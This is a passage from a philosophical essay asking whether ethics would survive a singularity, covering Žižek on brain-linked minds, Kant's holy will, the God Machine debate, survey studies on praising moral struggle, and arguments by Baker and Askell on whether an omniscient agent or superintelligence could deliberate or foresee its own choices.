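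Žižek has a better reply, which doesn't need Kant's passage. In the 2019 paper he says that people experience themselves as free because their thoughts are at a distance from reality, so they can dream and make thought experiments without consequences. A man at a family dinner can imagine pouring gravy over his brother-in-law and decide not to do it. If imagining it were enough to make it happen, he would have no chance to decide against it.

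This argument is about deliberation, and it is probably the best one in these texts, because nobody can reason about whether to do something if thinking about it is enough to do it. How far the argument applies depends on how the implant works. A device that waited for a deliberate signal would leave the man's thoughts as private and harmless as they are now. Customers would have good reasons to insist on such a device, since few people want to publish everything that crosses their minds. Deliberation would end only if the link gave users no way to hold a thought back, and an implant could connect minds without going nearly that far.

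Other Kantians are calmer about the singularity. In *Singularity and the Limits of the Human Subject*, Zhang and Giordano (2025) use Kant to examine AI in terms of motivation, moral responsibility and the limits of the human subject. They conclude that the singularity is a natural result of human reason and innovation, and not necessarily a threat. They are right that a Kantian view of the singularity doesn't have to be pessimistic, but a product of human reason can still be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are.

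### Achievements that depend on obstacles

The other argument in *The digital police state* does not depend on Kant's remarks about puppets. Žižek claims that humanity's highest achievements are rooted in failure, mortality and sexuality, which people experience as obstacles to a higher life. He argues that these obstacles also give people their idea of perfection. People imagine they would reach that perfection if the obstacles were gone, but they would lose the idea of it along with the obstacles.

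He illustrates this with some odd examples. Winemakers, he says, discovered champagne when a fermentation went wrong and they learned to like the result. Courtly love made desire into an art by endlessly postponing its satisfaction. Hegel noticed that small children like to draw in colour and later prefer a grey pencil. He thought that having less to work with allowed them to express more, whereas some educators blame the change on schools that crush creativity. In *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, Hugh Grant stammers and repeats himself while trying to tell a woman he loves her. His failure to say it properly proves that he means it, and he would have sounded like a robot if he had said it smoothly.

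Žižek treats ignorance in this argument as one imperfection among several, and the body, death and the clumsiness of language count just as much. His concern is therefore finitude in general, so someone convinced that ethics doesn't require ignorance still has to consider the argument.

The examples don't all support the same claim. Champagne may have begun as an accident, but winemakers now make it on purpose. Its history shows that an obstacle can lead to something good, a much weaker claim than that the good thing can't last without the obstacle. Grant's stammer is closer to what Žižek needs, because the woman relies on it as evidence of his love. If she could feel what he felt, she would no longer need the evidence, and he could love her just as much.

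Žižek still expects that something would be lost. He asks whether getting what we want directly might make it worthless. He imagines a device that stimulates the pleasure neurons and produces a stronger orgasm than any lover could. He suspects that the user would end up like Freud's melancholic, who has what he desired but no longer desires it. This is plausible for some pleasures. Looking up the answers to a crossword, for example, can make completing it less satisfying.

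The argument is less plausible for ethics, which Žižek's examples hardly touch. One could extend it to virtues such as courage and forgiveness, which would have little use in a world without danger or wrongdoing. But firefighters don't regret a year without fires, although they have fewer chances to be brave, and they still have to keep their promises and tell the truth. To show that obligation itself depends on some obstacle, Žižek would have to say which obstacle it is.

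Žižek would also have to show that the singularity removes it, and his own description suggests that many obstacles would remain. He imagines a sadist who shares the sensations of the person he is torturing, and asks whether the sadist would enjoy them as an extra thrill or break down from the clash between the two experiences. From cases like this he concludes that there may be no single singularity, only a patchwork of shared experiences that conflict and have to stay limited. Somebody would have to decide who shares what, and somebody would control that mechanism. Žižek thinks that being able to shut oneself off would be a new kind of freedom and power. The victim could still be wronged in such a world, and whoever ran the connections would have obligations to the people connected.

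*The Singularity of Žižek*, a PopMatters review of *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020), presents the argument about obstacles mainly as a reply to people who hope the singularity will undo the Fall. On this reading, people's sense of loss makes them imagine a paradise that never existed, so no technology can take them back to it. The review says that Žižek doesn't deny the singularity but wants to rescue it from simplification. This seems a fair account of his aim, and it means that the argument is better at showing that a merged humanity would not be in paradise than at showing that it would be beyond good and evil.

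### What would be left of the person

In the 2019 paper, Žižek doesn't conclude that a person who merged with the others would simply come to an end. He separates two things that usually go together, a person's feelings, memories, fears and hopes, and the one who has them and can step back from any of them. He calls the one who has them the subject, a term he takes from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and from German philosophy.

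Žižek compares the merging of minds to Buddhist enlightenment, in which a person also stops experiencing herself as the thinker of her thoughts. But he says the enlightened person gains distance from her feelings, while the merged person is immersed in everyone's. He also takes from the German philosopher J. G. Fichte the idea that a self exists only by actively taking itself up. He applies this to Raphael Samuel, an Indian man who announced that he would sue his parents for giving birth to him without his consent. Žižek thinks the complaint has some merit, since nobody chooses a body or a childhood, but that being a self requires making them one's own. He asks whether anyone could still do this after merging.

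Žižek's answer in 2019 is that the wealth of inner experience might be lost in the collective, while the subject survived as an almost empty point, cut off from everything it used to feel. The subject would be "divided more than ever". It would keep a minimal distance from the collective thought, which would bring both a new kind of suffering and a new hope.

Žižek's reason is that a loss can still be felt as an absence. He illustrates this with a joke from the film *Ninotchka*, in which a customer asks for coffee without cream. The waiter apologises that they have no cream, only milk, and asks if he can bring coffee without milk instead. The coffee is the same either way, but what is missing from it is different. Žižek thinks that what human life loses in the singularity would remain missing in this way, and that the subject would exist as the place where its absence was felt.

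If he is right, something important for ethics survives, because a being that can keep its distance from a thought passing through the collective might be able to refuse it. Deliberation and responsibility need at least that ability, but they also need memories and attachments. The woman with the debt can't decide to repay it unless she remembers borrowing the money. A subject without any memories or attachments would be free to refuse, but it would have nothing in particular to refuse or to do.

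By May 2026 Žižek had come to the opposite conclusion. In the Munich talk he says that full immersion in Neuralink would make the subject disappear, leaving a loose collection of fantasies, memories and longings that belonged to nobody. He disagrees with some theorists of AI who expect the inner life to go and the pure form of the subject to stay, but doesn't mention that he had defended their view himself.

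The later position gives more support to the claim that a singularity would abolish ethics. If no one is left who could step back from a longing, no one can deliberate or be held responsible. But Žižek starts from the same thought in both texts, that a direct link would close the gap between inner life and outside reality. In 2019 he inferred that people would still feel the gap, and in 2026 that nobody would be left to feel it. Neither text describes how an observer could tell the two outcomes apart in a merged mind, and Žižek doesn't explain in the talk why his earlier inference was wrong.

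In *Harari's 2030s*, published at the end of August, Žižek (2026) also begins to look for the break outside implants. He agrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that humanity as we have known it is ending, because language is ceasing to be a human tool and starting to act on its own. This change would affect even people who never get implants, but it would leave their desires, their bodies and most of their ignorance unchanged. The argument that ethics disappears along with human limits is therefore much weaker for them.

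## Beings that cannot do wrong: Kant's holy will and the God Machine

A being might be unable to do wrong because it never wants to, like Kant's holy will, or because something stops it, like people living under the God Machine, a device that the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined in 2012. These people may want to do something terrible, but the machine changes their minds before they act. If moral choice requires the power to do wrong, then a holy will makes no moral choices, and people under the machine make fewer than they think.

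### A will that nothing could tempt

A clerk alone with an open till knows that he should leave the money, but he also wants it. Because he might take it, he experiences morality as an order. Kant calls such orders imperatives and says that they all contain the word "ought". In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, better known as the *Groundwork*), he explains that an imperative expresses how a law of reason applies to a will that may not follow it. A holy will always follows the law, because it sees what is good, wants it, and has no other desires that could lead it astray. Orders would be pointless for such a will, so Kant says that "ought is here out of place" (volume 4, page 414 of the Academy edition).

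In the same passage, Kant describes a perfectly good will as "equally subject to objective laws", so morality still applies to it. As a rough comparison, the rule of English grammar that requires "two dogs" rather than "two dog" applies to both learners and native speakers, but only learners need to be told to follow it.

In the book's preface, Kant says that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, and that the basis of this obligation is not to be found in human nature or the circumstances of human life. This is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of the argument from human limits, because he thinks those limits explain why people experience morality as an order but not why lying is wrong.

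A person who lost all temptation would therefore no longer have orders to struggle to obey. Kant would also stop calling her virtuous, because in the *Critique of Practical Reason* he reserves that word for moral strength in a fight against one's own desires. But he ranks holiness above virtue, and his argument for immortality depends on the duty to pursue holiness. If a singularity removed temptation, it would give people the holiness that Kant thought they should spend eternity trying to reach.

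The rest of ethics would mostly survive. The clerk would leave the money because it belongs to somebody else, so his honesty would have moral worth. A doctor without temptations would still have to work out whether to give a patient news he has asked not to hear, because she could want to do right without knowing what is right. If she promised a friend a lift to hospital and was late because she misjudged the traffic, she would owe him an apology.

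All this assumes that she acts well because she sees why she should. Kant says that only the idea of the good moves a holy will, but a being can be reliably harmless without having one. The members of the hive mind in *Pluribus* refuse to kill, though their refusal looks more like a compulsion than an insight.

It is also doubtful that a singularity would produce a being that cannot do wrong. Whether more intelligence makes an agent good is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of Hare's archangel. Kant thought that any creature with needs would have desires that might conflict with morality. This would include people who had merged with machines as long as they could still be hungry or lonely, even if an engineer had weakened their greed.

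### Whether a rule can bind someone who cannot break it

One objection to Kant is that a rule binds only those who could break it. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues for something like this in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She discusses the rule that people should take the means to their ends. A man who says he wants to get fit but spends every evening on the sofa seems to break this rule. But on one theory, which goes back to Hume, whatever a person does shows what he wanted most. In that case the man wanted to be on the sofa more than he wanted to get fit, and he took the means to that end. Korsgaard points out that on this theory nobody could ever break the rule. She argues that a rule nobody could break can't guide anyone, so it can't be a rule about what people ought to do.

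In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Douglas Lavin (2004) separates a weaker and a stronger reading of the general thesis behind this argument. The weaker reading requires that something count as breaking the rule, while the stronger requires that the person under the rule be capable of breaking it. On a chess website that refuses illegal moves, for example, moving a rook diagonally would break the rules, so the weaker condition holds, but no player can do it. If the stronger reading were correct, the rules of chess would not apply to these games, and it is hard to see what game the players would be playing.

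Korsgaard's complaint about the man on the sofa depends only on the weaker reading, that something must count as breaking the rule, because on the theory she attacks nothing would. A holy will meets this condition, since God would break the moral law if he lied, even if he can't lie. Only the stronger reading, that the agent must be able to break the rule, would put a holy will outside morality.

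Lavin argues that philosophers like Korsgaard cannot accept the stronger reading, because they hold that the basic rules of reason come from what it is to act. As Fix explains in *The Error Condition*, Lavin agrees with them that being able to act consists partly in being able to follow these rules. If the rules bound only agents who could break them, being able to act would also consist partly in being able to break them. That would be strange. Fluent English speakers make mistakes when they are tired, but learning English did not include learning to make mistakes.

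The argument won't persuade someone who thinks the rules of reason come from somewhere else. They could point out that "ought" seems to imply a risk of failure. If a health visitor tells a devoted mother that she ought to feed her baby, the mother will probably be offended by the suggestion that she might not. But she still thinks she has an obligation to feed her baby, and she would be appalled by a mother who thought otherwise.

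Even if morality applies to an agent who can't do wrong, she may not seem free, and people usually give credit only for what someone does freely. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, answers that praise and blame have different conditions. Someone who does wrong is to blame only if she could have done otherwise, but someone who does right for the right reasons is free and responsible even if she could not. Wolf notes that people praise a man when they say he couldn't hurt a fly. But if a man steals because of a compulsion he can't resist, his inability excuses him.

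*Freedom and Reason*, a paper on Wolf's work, reports that she asks why anyone would even want to be able to act on reasons other than goodness and truth. One answer is that people might want a safeguard in case their idea of goodness is wrong. This is sensible for humans, but it isn't an objection to Wolf, because her free agent responds to what really is good. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a more restricted version of her asymmetry and also concludes that responsibility for praiseworthy actions doesn't always require having been able to act differently.

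Wolf's view justifies admiring agents who cannot do wrong only if they cannot do it because they see the reasons against it. We don't admire a prisoner for not robbing a bank when a locked cell is what prevents him.

### Whether people give more credit for a struggle

The idea that goodness without temptation doesn't count may appeal to people partly because it fits ordinary moral feeling. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom tested that feeling in four studies, published as *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016). The first, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, involved 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults. They heard about two children who both kept a promise to tidy up toys or dishes. One found it hard because she also wanted to break her promise, while the other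 found it easy. When participants gave one of the two a prize for doing something good, 78% of the children chose the one who had felt no conflict, while 69% of the adults chose the one who had struggled.

Later studies in the series added stories about helping a sibling and lying to a parent, tested children up to the age of eight, and asked which character was "more good". The difference between children and adults remained, but it may have less to do with temptation than with sacrifice. *She Helped Even Though She Wanted to Play* found that most eight- and nine-year-olds also favoured the character who had overcome a difficulty, as long as the story didn't say that she wanted two conflicting things at once. If people admire sacrifice, they could also admire a holy will, provided it had something to lose. For example, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger loses it even if she was never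 tempted to keep it.

The adults' preference for the struggler has not held up well for serious wrongs. In *Most people do not "value the struggle"*, McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024) asked a group of people to invent situations in which resisting an immoral temptation would be more virtuous than never feeling it. The researchers turned the answers into ten stories and showed them to 350 other American adults. Although the first group had tried to favour the struggler, most readers preferred the untempted person (72% when they had to choose who was "more good", and 75% when a scale allowed a tie). No story produced a majority for the struggler. In a further study with 225 people, 78% preferred the untempted person when the temptation was to harm a stranger, and 81% when the possible victim was a friend or a sibling.

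McManus and colleagues suggest a reason for the different result, though they did not rerun the original stories. Starmans and Bloom's untempted child doesn't like playing outside, so tidying up may look like something she would have done anyway. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) tested this with 328 adults, using fairly harmless temptations such as watching football instead of writing a job application. On average, 63% of participants gave more praise to the struggler when the story said that the untempted person disliked the alternative, compared with 53% when it didn't. The child's dislike of playing outside therefore explains part of the adults' preference. Her age apparently explains none of it, since the struggler's advantage over the untempted person was about the same whether the characters were adults or children.

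The seriousness of the temptation probably matters more. In another study from the same paper, 310 adults read about both harmless and immoral temptations. When the temptation was immoral, they praised the untempted person more than the person who resisted it. For harmless temptations there was no overall difference in praise, and the results varied with which stories the participants had read first. This makes sense if a temptation is evidence about someone's character. A man shows willpower when he turns off the football to work or stops himself from stealing a wallet, but only the urge to steal would make his friends trust him less.

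The surveys show that not everyone feels goodness is worthless without a struggle, but they don't show whether those who do feel it are mistaken. They also didn't test how people judge someone who is unable to do wrong, since the woman who returns the wallet without a second thought could have kept it. Even the participants who preferred the person who struggled were comparing two good people. *Temptation and Virtue* includes a study that varied both inner conflict and conduct. Doing wrong rather than right lowered a person's rating by nearly three points on a seven-point scale, while inner conflict made a difference of about a tenth of a point among those who did right.

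### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson came to the God Machine through moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave better. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes someone who knows he ought to help the global poor but doesn't feel enough sympathy to do it. A drug might strengthen his capacity for sympathy, but he would still need to notice the suffering and judge what to do about it. Persson and Savulescu had proposed making men more like women in this respect, because they think women generally have more sympathy. The philosopher John Harris, one of their most persistent critics, agrees that this would not make men less free, since women are no less free than men.

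An earlier paper of theirs, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argues that enhancement can't threaten freedom at all. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, then a drug that makes them do what they think is good more often takes no freedom away. If freedom requires that causes leave some choices open, then no drug could fully determine what people do, because their freedom would limit its effect. But a drug could close off choices that had been open, and on the second view that would be a loss of freedom. The drug would also make people do what they *think* is good, and they may be wrong. Given what Aquinas and Locke believed about slavery, a drug that made them act on their convictions more consistently would not have helped the slaves.

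The God Machine, which Savulescu and Persson introduced in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), works differently, and they admit that it isn't moral enhancement in their sense. Their 2016 paper describes it as a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It acts only to prevent extreme wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. Suppose a man is about to decide to poison his aunt for her money. The machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. If he then decides to take twenty pounds from her purse, the machine does nothing. Persson and Savulescu limit it this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

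The machine takes away the nephew's power to act on a few of the worst desires a person could have, but he is still tempted, because he still wants the money. Most people never come close to deciding to commit murder, so the machine would hardly ever affect them.

Harris had stated his objection before the God Machine appeared, in response to Persson and Savulescu's proposal that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) draws on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks even God could not have made people unable to fall and still left them free. He thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Without that gap, he says, goodness can't be a choice, and virtue disappears because "There is no virtue in doing what you must."

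Wolf relies on a difference between two senses of "must". A woman held at gunpoint must hand over her savings, and a mother must, in another sense, spend hers on an operation for her child. Harris is right about the woman at gunpoint, but the mother would also say that she had no choice, and people would admire her for it. Jonathan Pugh, in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds other ambiguities in the freedom to fall. It might be a freedom to act wrongly or a freedom to want to, and someone could lose the power to act on wicked motives while keeping the motives. Pugh adds that Harris's several accounts of why this freedom matters don't always seem consistent.

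For people whose minds the machine never changes, Persson and Savulescu base their reply on a famous example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can control what Jones decides, but will interfere only if Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

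The aunt may also have a niece who would inherit as much as the nephew. The niece thinks of the poison once and rejects it because her aunt has been kind to her and wants to live. The machine would have stopped her from deciding to poison her aunt. But it never acted, so its presence doesn't explain her decision and is no reason to deny her credit for it.

Harris answers in *How to Be Good* (2016) that she is like someone sitting in a room that she doesn't know is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree that this person isn't free to leave, but say that if she wants to stay, she stays freely. They then suppose that she doesn't know whether the door is locked and doesn't check, because she wants to stay anyway. It would be odd if her freedom in staying depended on a lock that she had freely chosen not to test. This seems right, but it leaves Harris with a smaller point, that someone can act freely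 and still have fewer options than she thinks.

Several philosophers, including Carl Ginet, have tried to defeat Frankfurt's example with a dilemma. The best-known version concerns how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then causes had already fixed it, and people who think freedom requires open choices won't agree that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could still have surprised Black. Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, replies that Ginet's own version rests on faulty conditions and that Frankfurt's supporters can escape it by expanding the example.

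The God Machine can avoid the problem of the sign, because Persson and Savulescu allow it to act immediately after a decision. But if the machine waits until then, people keep their freedom to fall, because they can still decide to commit murder even though it stops them from carrying it out. The nephew would have decided, for a few nanoseconds, to kill his aunt, and it isn't absurd to blame him for that, even if he can no longer remember it.

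Harris also objects that if the niece had a duty she couldn't help fulfilling, this would refute the principle that people can only have duties they are able to fulfill. Persson and Savulescu answer that she ought to leave her aunt alive and can do so. The principle doesn't require that she also be able to kill her. The stronger reading of the thesis that Lavin examined surprisingly implies that the machine abolishes the duty not to murder. But the aunt has the same claim to her life as before. If the machine broke down one night, nobody would think that her niece had only just acquired a duty not to poison her.

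The nephew is in a worse position. He spares his aunt only because the machine changed his mind, so he earns no credit for it. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris insists that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not merely happening to do no evil. He accuses Persson and Savulescu of having changed their position. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) deny this and say that they were talking about two different things: moral enhancement, and interventions that improve behaviour but undermine freedom. They count the God Machine among the interventions that undermine freedom. So neither side thinks that the machine makes the nephew a better man. They disagree about whether the aunt's life is worth the interference, and on that question it is easy to agree with Persson and Savulescu.

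Changing an intention may be harder than they suppose. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* questions whether the machine makes sense, because intentions normally depend on beliefs and desires. The nephew wants the money and believes that poison would get it for him. If the machine deletes only his intention, he still has the same reasons to form it again a second later. The machine would have to keep deleting it, weaken his greed, or make him believe that the poison wouldn't work, and each further change would leave him with less of his own mind.

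Since nobody notices when the machine intervenes, the niece can't know that it never corrected her. Perhaps she had decided to use the poison and the machine gave her the kind thought she remembers. If the thought was her own, she deserves no less credit, but she can't be sure that it was. Kant would not have found this very unusual, since he says in the *Groundwork* that nobody can be certain of having acted purely from duty even once, because self-love is so easily mistaken for duty.

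### Fichte's police

In *The digital police state: Fichte's Revenge on Hegel*, Žižek recalls an older plan for preventing wrongdoing. In a book on law from 1796 and 1797, Fichte described a state that would try to make unlawful acts materially impossible, so that it seldom had to punish anyone. The police would be able to identify everyone wherever they went. Citizens would carry papers describing their appearance, some with a portrait.

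Hegel made fun of Fichte's police in 1801, calculating that every citizen would keep at least half a dozen others busy supervising him, and that each of those would need half a dozen more, without end. His more serious objection was that such a state was a machine in which rules held separate individuals in place, when they should have been a people with a life in common. Computers have weakened the first objection, as Žižek's subtitle suggests, because they can do the supervising, and the God Machine would get rid of the police altogether.

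Harris asks who could challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which would decide whether the machine should prevent borderline acts. But they would put some acts, such as torturing innocent people, on a list that nobody could change. If members were about to vote to allow torture, the machine would change their minds too. They defend this by pointing out that voters can make terrible mistakes, as they did in Germany before Hitler came to power in 1933.

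Robert Sparrow objects that people under the God Machine would be unfree even if it never acted. In *Better living through chemistry*, he borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being at anyone's mercy. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Whoever controls the God Machine would have this kind of power over everyone else. Persson and Savulescu reply to a similar complaint from Harris by comparing the machine to ordinary laws, which also restrict freedom without enslaving anyone. This comparison doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because citizens can break a bad law or campaign to repeal it, whereas a machine that can edit their intentions could also stop them from wanting to.

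Sparrow's objection is a good reason not to build the machine, which its inventors don't expect to see in the foreseeable future. But it doesn't show that people living under the machine would have no moral choices. Even a slave can keep a promise or betray a friend, and his master can wrong him. Hegel's worry about a life in common also has less force against a machine that stops only the worst crimes. The aunt would still have to decide which of her relatives to trust with her purse, even if she no longer had to trust them not to murder her.

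## An all-knowing agent: whether it could still decide what to do

The niece who thinks of poisoning her aunt and rejects the idea has made a decision, even if it took her only a moment. If she had been omniscient, she would already have known that she was going to reject it, and it isn't clear what she would have had left to decide. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that she would have had nothing left to decide. This is the strongest argument that choice needs some ignorance, because it doesn't rely on fear, temptation or any other feature of human psychology, and so, if it works, it also applies to machines and gods.

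### Two ways of knowing what one will do

On Thursday evening, a woman wonders whether to spend Saturday with her sister, who has just come out of hospital. She thinks about how low her sister sounded on the phone and how much work she would have to put off, and decides to go. She now knows where she will be on Saturday because she has decided.

Suppose instead that a scientist scans her brain while she is still undecided, works out from the scan that she will be on the 9:15 train, and tells her so. If she is certain he is right, she again knows where she will be on Saturday. But this time her knowledge comes from his prediction rather than from weighing her sister's needs against her work. She could go on weighing them, but that seems pointless when she already knows what she will do.

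Baker calls knowledge of one's future acts deliberative if it comes from one's own decision, and non-deliberative if it comes from any other source, such as a brain scan, an oracle or long experience of one's own habits. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes predictions, which rest on evidence, from decisions, which rest on reasons for acting. In its example, a student volunteers for a psychology experiment, and the researchers put a chip in his brain that can control his thoughts. They let him know that they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will go for a walk, but he hasn't decided to.

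### The argument

Baker revises his premises several times to deal with objections. In their final form, they are:

1. An agent that is certain, on grounds other than its own deliberation, that it will do something cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about at least one possible action.
3. An omniscient agent is certain, on grounds other than its own deliberation, about everything it will do.

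If an agent were both omniscient and perfectly rational, it would already be certain about everything it would ever do (premise 3), so it couldn't rationally deliberate about any of it (premise 1). But premise 2 requires that it be able to deliberate about something. So no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

The premises mention certainty because ordinary knowledge leaves room for deliberation. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but he can still think about whether to finish it, because this time he might have the willpower. An omniscient agent can't think it might act differently from how it expects to act. It knows that it is omniscient, so it can dismiss any evidence against what it believes. And if it were even slightly unsure of each thing it knew, it would be very unsure that everything on a long enough list of those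 things was true, so it wouldn't know the truth that the whole list is true.

The agent's certainty also has grounds other than deliberation. Even if it had once decided what to do on Saturday, it could infer where it would be from the state of its own brain, the laws of nature or the consequences of catching the train, all of which it would know.

### Where the argument comes from, and who has objected

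The American philosopher Isaac Levi used the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." In one of his examples, Sam is certain that he won't hand over his wallet, so as far as Sam is concerned, handing it over isn't possible.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) goes further and argues that people shouldn't even assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Suppose the woman would rather visit her sister than stay at home, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she goes. She can buy the ticket and then go, so she would accept any price up to £10. Normally, only someone certain of an event would pay the full £10 for such a ticket. So if her bets measured her beliefs, she would be certain of going, staying at home would no longer be a serious possibility, and she would have nothing to choose between.

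Levi was restating an argument that Rabinowicz had criticised in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Rabinowicz thinks the bet is a bad measure here because the offer itself affects what she will do. Before anyone offers her a bet, she may well think that she will probably go. The thought may even be useful, because people can save time by not considering options they are very unlikely to choose. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the slogan and suggests further uses for such probabilities. Rabinowicz and Hájek seem to be right, but Baker can agree with them, since his premises concern only certainty.

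Kapitan (1984) had already raised the problem for an all-knowing God in *Can God Make Up His Mind?*. According to Baker, Kapitan argued in a later paper that people can deliberate only about what is still open relative to everything they believe. On that view, a God who knew everything could not deliberate, because nothing would be open.

In *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, Hunt (1997) objects that this confuses what will happen with what has to happen. A commuter who believes she will take the 8:10 tomorrow doesn't believe she is unable to take the bus. Baker accepts that Kapitan can't simply assume otherwise, but tries to show that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would be a special case. Suppose the woman is such an agent, and that she will visit her sister.

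1. She is certain that she will go, and that she will go because she decides to.
2. She can't get rid of this certainty. Nobody can stop believing something at will, and no new evidence could rationally change her mind. Since her belief doesn't rest on deliberation, deliberating again wouldn't change it either.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide to do one thing while she is certain that she will do another.
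4. So she can't decide to stay at home.
5. She could then stay at home only by luck, for instance if the trains stopped running. But she will in fact go, so no such luck is coming.

Visiting her sister is therefore the only thing she can do, and she would be right to think like a fatalist. The commuter, however, can decide to take the bus and give up her belief about the train.

Her knowledge in step 4 doesn't force her to go. She believes that she will go only because it is true, and it is true because she will decide to go. If she had been going to decide otherwise, she would have been certain of that instead. Baker allows that she might have been free to stay at home in other circumstances, but he argues that once she has the certainty, she can't do anything about it. Even if she is still free in some sense, whether she will go is not an open question for her, which makes it hard to deliberate.

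Carlson (2002), in *Deliberation, Foreknowledge, and Morality as a Guide to Action*, points out that someone who knows from the scan that she will go could still believe that her deliberation will cause her to go. Deliberating would then have a point, since without it she might stay at home. Baker agrees that she can believe both, but he doesn't see how she could rationally deliberate while knowing what she was going to conclude. A schoolboy who has looked up the answer to a sum can still work through it, and he may learn something. But he isn't finding out the answer, and if he has no doubts about the book, he isn't checking it either.

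Rabinowicz also suggests that a prediction and a decision might coexist in one mind if it consists of separate modules, since some predictions could be kept out of the module that makes choices. Baker calls this bracketing and replies that it makes sense to ignore information only when it is irrelevant or misleading, as when he ignores his students' musical tastes while marking their papers. But some theories define the right choice as whatever a fully informed agent would choose, so they provide no independent way to identify irrelevant information. An archer may aim into the wind to hit a target, but that would be pointless if the target were defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot landed.

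### What the argument leaves open

Those theories are Baker's real target. The philosopher Michael Smith, for example, holds that what a person has most reason to do is whatever she would do, or would advise herself to do, if she were omniscient and perfectly rational. If such an agent is impossible, it can't explain anyone's reasons. Baker takes no position on theories that use an ideal agent or observer to explain only moral obligation. He suspects the argument causes trouble for some of them but not others. He also thinks these theories might be able to justify bracketing, because they can appeal to reasons that don't come from the ideal agent.

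So he argues that omniscience threatens deliberation, one of the four parts of ethics, but not that it would abolish ethics. If the woman had promised to visit her sister, she would still be obliged to go, even if she were certain that she would.

Her visit might also have moral worth. A mother who snatches her child back from the kerb acts for an excellent reason without deliberating. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Baker discusses, argues that rational action depends on such unreflective responses, and that conscious deliberation is a safeguard for when they go wrong. An agent whose responses never went wrong wouldn't need to deliberate.

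Baker replies that a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate, whether or not it needs to. Without that ability, its good judgement would be fragile and partly a matter of luck. He suggests it would be less able to resist advertisements for the benefits of ignorance. This is a fair reason to call such an agent less than perfectly rational, but an agent doesn't have to be perfectly rational to visit a sister out of kindness.

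Another possibility is that the agent chooses not to know certain things. In *Omniscience and Ignorance*, Pritchard (2021) suggests that God might leave some truths unknown without being ignorant of them, because nothing prevents him from knowing them. An agent could perhaps leave its own decisions unknown in this way and deliberate about them as people do.

Baker considers a similar proposal and finds that the agent would have to give up more knowledge than it seems. If it knew the state of its brain and the laws of nature, it could deduce what it would do. So it would have to be ignorant of those facts too, or else fail to draw a conclusion it knew it could draw, which he regards as a worse kind of irrationality. His objection may hold for a being that reasons without effort, but any real agent needs time and energy to reason, so it doesn't draw most of the conclusions that follow from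 what it knows.

### Whether a superintelligence could foresee its own decisions

A superintelligence would be in the position Baker describes only if it were certain in advance of everything it would do. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell uses a short argument to show that some agents couldn't have this certainty. She imagines researchers who have built a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One of their subjects, Bob, does the opposite of whatever he learns he will probably do. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its predictions. The researchers then ask it what he will do once he has seen its answer.

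Suppose that Bob can either press a button or leave it alone.

1. If the machine predicts that he will press the button, Bob reads the prediction and leaves the button alone.
2. If it predicts that he will leave the button alone, he reads that and presses it.
3. Either way the prediction is wrong, so the machine has no correct answer to give him.

Bob doesn't have to be random or mysterious to make the prediction fail. A lamp could do the same if someone wired it to come on whenever the machine predicted darkness. A more intelligent machine would do no better, because Bob could still read its prediction in time to act on it.

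Askell finds three assumptions that can't all be true: one process always predicts correctly, another always does the opposite of what it reads, and somebody connects them. One could deny that Bob can rebel, just as most people deny that a time traveller could kill his own grandfather, but this is hard to believe when Bob is responding to somebody else's prediction. Askell is inclined to accept that agents like Bob aren't always predictable, and she doesn't find this very worrying, because in these cases the prediction affects what the agent does.

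A superintelligence that tried to foresee its own acts would be both the machine and Bob. Askell notes that this might make a difference. Perhaps Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to press the button and pressing it, in which case he could never defy that prediction. But the prediction would be deliberative knowledge, which he has only because he has made up his mind, so it would come too late to replace his deliberation.

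Under this argument, Bob is still entirely predictable to anyone who doesn't tell him the prediction. A second machine could look at the first machine's answer, predict the opposite and keep that prediction from Bob.

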